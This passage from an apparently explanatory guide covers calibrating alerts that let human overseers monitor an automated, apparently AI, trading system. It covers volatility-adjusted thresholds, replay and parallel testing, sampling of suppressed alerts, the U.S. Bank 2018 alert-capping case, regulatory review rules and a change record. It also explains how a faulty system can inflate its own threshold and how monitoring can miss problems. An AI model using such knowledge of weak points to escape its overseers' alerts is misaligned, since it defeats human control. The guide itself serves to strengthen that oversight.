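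In the example, moving some alerts to the daily report brings the firm within its budget of 24 before it raises any threshold. Raising the order-rate threshold is still reasonable because the system has changed. Doing so leaves room for 14 more alerts a day, which the firm could use to lower a threshold that misses too much.

### Adjusting for volatility

The largest reduction in the example comes from the rule on price moves. The system trades 40 stocks, and the rule checks each one every hour for eight hours, or 320 checks a day. It fires when a price has moved by more than 1.5% in either direction. In a normal market the standard deviation of hourly moves is 0.5%, so the threshold is three standard deviations.

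Suppose a rule alerts on any move larger than 1.5% in either direction, and moves follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The threshold is then three standard deviations, and the rule fires 0.27% of the time. If the standard deviation doubles to 1%, the threshold is only one and a half standard deviations, and the rule fires 13.4% of the time, about 50 times as often.

| Market and threshold | Threshold | Checks that fire | Alerts per day | Loss on a €5 million position at the threshold |
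|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal market, fixed | 1.5% | 0.27% | 0.9 | €75,000 |
| Volatile market, fixed | 1.5% | 13.4% | 43 | €75,000 |
| Volatile market, adjusted | 3% | 0.27% | 0.9 | €150,000 |

A threshold of three current standard deviations brings the number of alerts back to normal. But it also allows price moves twice as large before an alert fires, and the firm's capital hasn't grown to match, so the firm must also keep a fixed limit on losses. If that limit is €100,000, a loss of €120,000 still raises an alert, even though the price move that caused it is no longer unusual. When the loss limit fires often in a volatile market, the positions are probably too large, and the firm should shrink them instead of loosening the limit. Halving the €5 million position would bring the loss at the adjusted threshold back to €75,000.

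The factor of 50 depends heavily on the assumption that price moves follow a bell curve. Real prices make extreme moves more often than a bell curve predicts, so a three-standard-deviation rule fires more often in calm markets, and its firing rate grows by a smaller factor when volatility rises. Under a common alternative, Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the same doubling of volatility raises the share of checks that fire from 1.3% to 10.1%, or about eightfold. A firm should use its own price records to find out which distribution fits better.

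The adjustment also takes time. If the firm calculates the standard deviation from the last 20 trading days, one volatile day barely changes it, and the rule still fires on about 11% of checks. After ten volatile days, it fires on 1.8%. When the market calms down, the threshold stays too high for several weeks. After a full month of high volatility, it is six normal standard deviations, and ten calm days later it is still 4.7. During those weeks, the rule would miss many moves that it used to catch. A shorter window adapts faster but gives a less reliable estimate of the standard deviation.

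A  trading system's own mistakes can raise a volatility-adjusted threshold. If a faulty system buys a stock so fast that it drives up the price, the stock's measured volatility rises, and so does the threshold meant to catch the problem. Calculating volatility from the whole market instead of the stock would mostly prevent this. The firm can also cap the adjustment, for instance at twice the normal threshold.

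### Testing a change

The firm can replay recorded trading through the old and new rules and compare the alerts. Someone should review each real alert that only the old rule raises, because the change would remove it. In the example, the adjusted price rule might raise two of the five real alerts, while the loss limit catches the other three. If nothing caught those three, the change would need more work.

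Replaying recorded data can make higher thresholds look safer than they are. Suppose the firm considers raising a position alert from 60% of the limit to 80%. In the recorded data, few positions reach 80% and none of them causes a large loss. But this may be because the overseer responded to the alerts at 60% by reducing positions, which the new threshold would not have prompted. The firm should find every case in which the old alert led to action and estimate what would have happened without the alert.

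Ndichu and colleagues recommend comparing filters by how much each one shortens the queue at a fixed miss rate. If one filter removes 90% of all alerts and 10% of the real ones, while another removes 60% of all alerts and 1% of the real ones, the firm can't tell which is better until it adjusts them to the same miss rate. They also recommend reporting how a filter's performance declines over time, since a filter may stop working within months.

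In a parallel run, the new rule runs silently alongside the old one, as in the threshold panel's 20-day trial. The software shouldn't show the overseer which alerts the new rule would withhold, because the overseer might then dismiss them without checking. After 20 days, the firm counts how many of those alerts led to action. An overloaded overseer will have missed some that needed it, so a second person should also review a sample of them.

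Checks must continue after a change to the alerts takes effect. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish filtering, which removes alerts after the detection software raises them, from tuning, which changes the software so that it raises fewer. Filtering is easier to check because staff can examine the withheld alerts later, provided the old rule keeps running in the background and the firm logs those alerts.

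Suppose the firm withholds 20,000 alerts in a year, roughly what the example would produce if the market stayed volatile. Staff examine 300 of them at random and find no real problems. By the shortcut from the earlier section on thresholds (3 ÷ 300), the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 200 missed problems. To lower that limit to 20, staff would have to examine 3,000 alerts and still find none. At five minutes each, this would take 250 hours instead of 25.

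The firm can make better use of the time by treating alerts on the largest orders separately. If 200 of the 20,000 alerts concern orders above €1 million, staff can examine all 200 in about 17 hours and take the random sample of 300 from the rest. There could still be almost 200 misses, but only among smaller orders.

A random sample estimates the total number of misses, but it contains few alerts close to the threshold. To decide whether the threshold is too high, the firm should also sample the alerts just below it. If those alerts are real nearly as often as the ones just above the threshold, it excludes alerts that deserve review. A US bank ran this kind of test for years and ignored the results.

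### How U.S. Bank capped its alerts

U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, limited the number of money-laundering alerts to what its staff could handle. Its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted this account in the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, part of a February 2018 agreement to settle criminal charges.

The bank's software scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank had the software raise a fixed number of alerts instead of every alert above a certain risk level. Although the bank was growing, it cut that number from a high of 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009. It also had 22 rules for detecting suspicious activity and capped the alerts from the six that usually produced the most. In June 2013, a report on wire transfers flagged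 more than 57,000 customers (some possibly more than once), and staff reviewed fewer than 100.

To find out what it was missing, the bank had investigators examine samples of alerts just below the cut-offs. In November 2011 the employee in charge of the tests told a manager that, for the four rules tested, 30% to 80% of the sampled alerts had led to a report to the authorities over the past year. The *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, gives an average of 50%. These rates are strong evidence that the cut-offs were too high, but they don't apply to all the suppressed alerts, since the samples came from just below the cut-offs.

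Staff wanted to lower the alert thresholds but didn't have enough investigators. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers would eventually rise above the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The U.S. Attorney's Office calls this reason a pretext. The analysis behind it used a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers rose above the threshold, and didn't account for the delay in reviewing those who did.

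A new head of the anti-money-laundering program later ordered the bank to stop fixing the number of alerts from the scoring software. In February 2013 the bank replaced the fixed number with score thresholds chosen to produce about as many alerts. The software then raised between 380 and 610 alerts a month. The thresholds would have looked risk-based to anyone who saw only the settings, so a reviewer needs to ask how a firm chose its thresholds as well as what they are.

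The bank's handling of repeated alerts also shows that merging can hide new suspicious activity. An account that had triggered an alert under one of the rules in the previous 90 days could not trigger another, however suspicious its new activity was. According to FinCEN, a 2013 review of only three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive.

When the bank went back over old transactions, the reviews related to alert suppression led to 1,528 late reports, though they covered only some of the years in which the limits applied. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018) and FinCEN's assessment, payments to three authorities totaled $598 million after allowing for overlapping penalties. The payments also covered other failings, including a failure to report a customer who ran an illegal lending scheme.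 FinCEN separately fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

The case seems to contradict the advice to set an alert budget, since U.S. Bank also matched its number of alerts to its staffing. The legal position differs in that banks must report suspicious transactions, whereas no law requires a trading firm to have a person examine every unusual position. But trading firms have a similar duty to report possible market manipulation, and the FCA has found that a few employees handle large volumes of alerts for it at some firms. An alert budget is a poor defense if the firm fails to investigate signs of manipulation.

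For other trading alerts, a budget is a reasonable way to decide what the overseer examines first, but it doesn't show that the remaining alerts are harmless. If samples from below the cut-off keep revealing serious problems, the firm needs more reviewers, better rules or additional hard blocks. It can also reduce the AI's trading limits or switch off a strategy until staff can handle the alerts. U.S. Bank took none of these steps when its tests found problems, and it hid its alert limits from its main regulator.

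### Regular reviews and small changes

ESMA lets each firm decide how often to recalibrate its pre-trade controls, but wants the schedule to reflect how likely the underlying conditions are to change. A threshold that depends on volatility may therefore need monthly review, while a limit on order size in a stable market may need it only once a year. ESMA considers it good practice to test a control after each recalibration, before using it again, and then to monitor whether it still works. It also suggests retesting the algorithm when alert triggers change.

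The rules are more specific for systems that detect market manipulation. Article 13 of RTS 6, in the UK version of the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires firms to review these systems at least once a year. The review must cover the system's parameters and filters, including how well it limits both false positives and false negatives. A firm that reports only a drop in false positives has therefore covered only part of what the review requires.

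ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material, untested change in a model's output. Small changes to thresholds can add up in the same way. If a firm raises a position alert by 5% ten times, starting at 60% of the limit, the alert ends up at almost 98% of the limit, where it is nearly useless. The firm should compare each new threshold with the last one it fully tested, not with the previous one. It could, for instance, require a new test when the cumulative change exceeds 10%.

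Temporary changes need an end date, as Citigroup's loosened price control showed. FINRA found that some firms changed credit and capital limits during the day without approval or written reasons, or failed to return them to their original values. It recommends reviewing any software that restores the limits automatically, because the software can fail too.

### The change record

A short record for every change makes these reviews possible. For the price rule in the example, it might look like this:

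| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | From a fixed 1.5% to three times current market volatility, with a maximum of 3% |
| Reason | Volatility has doubled; the rule fired 855 times in 20 days, and 5 alerts were real |
| Evidence | In replay, the new rule raised 2 of the 5 real alerts and the loss limit caught the other 3; a 20-day parallel run found no further misses |
| Known risk | The rule allows price moves twice as large; the €100,000 loss limit stays in place |
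| Approvers | The responsible trader, the risk controller and a compliance officer |
| Expiry date | After 60 trading days, unless all three renew it |
| Conditions for early reversal | A withheld alert proves to be a fault that cost more than €20,000, or volatility stays within 20% of its old level for ten days |

The conditions for reversal should contain numbers, because with a condition like "if the rule performs badly", people will argue about whether it has been met after something has gone wrong. The review also has to take place before the expiry date, because if the market is still volatile when the old threshold returns, the overseer will get 43 price alerts a day again.

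It makes sense to require all three approvers to loosen a threshold but let the risk controller restore the old one alone. If the controller restores it by mistake, the overseer loses some time, and the three approvers can discuss it the next morning.
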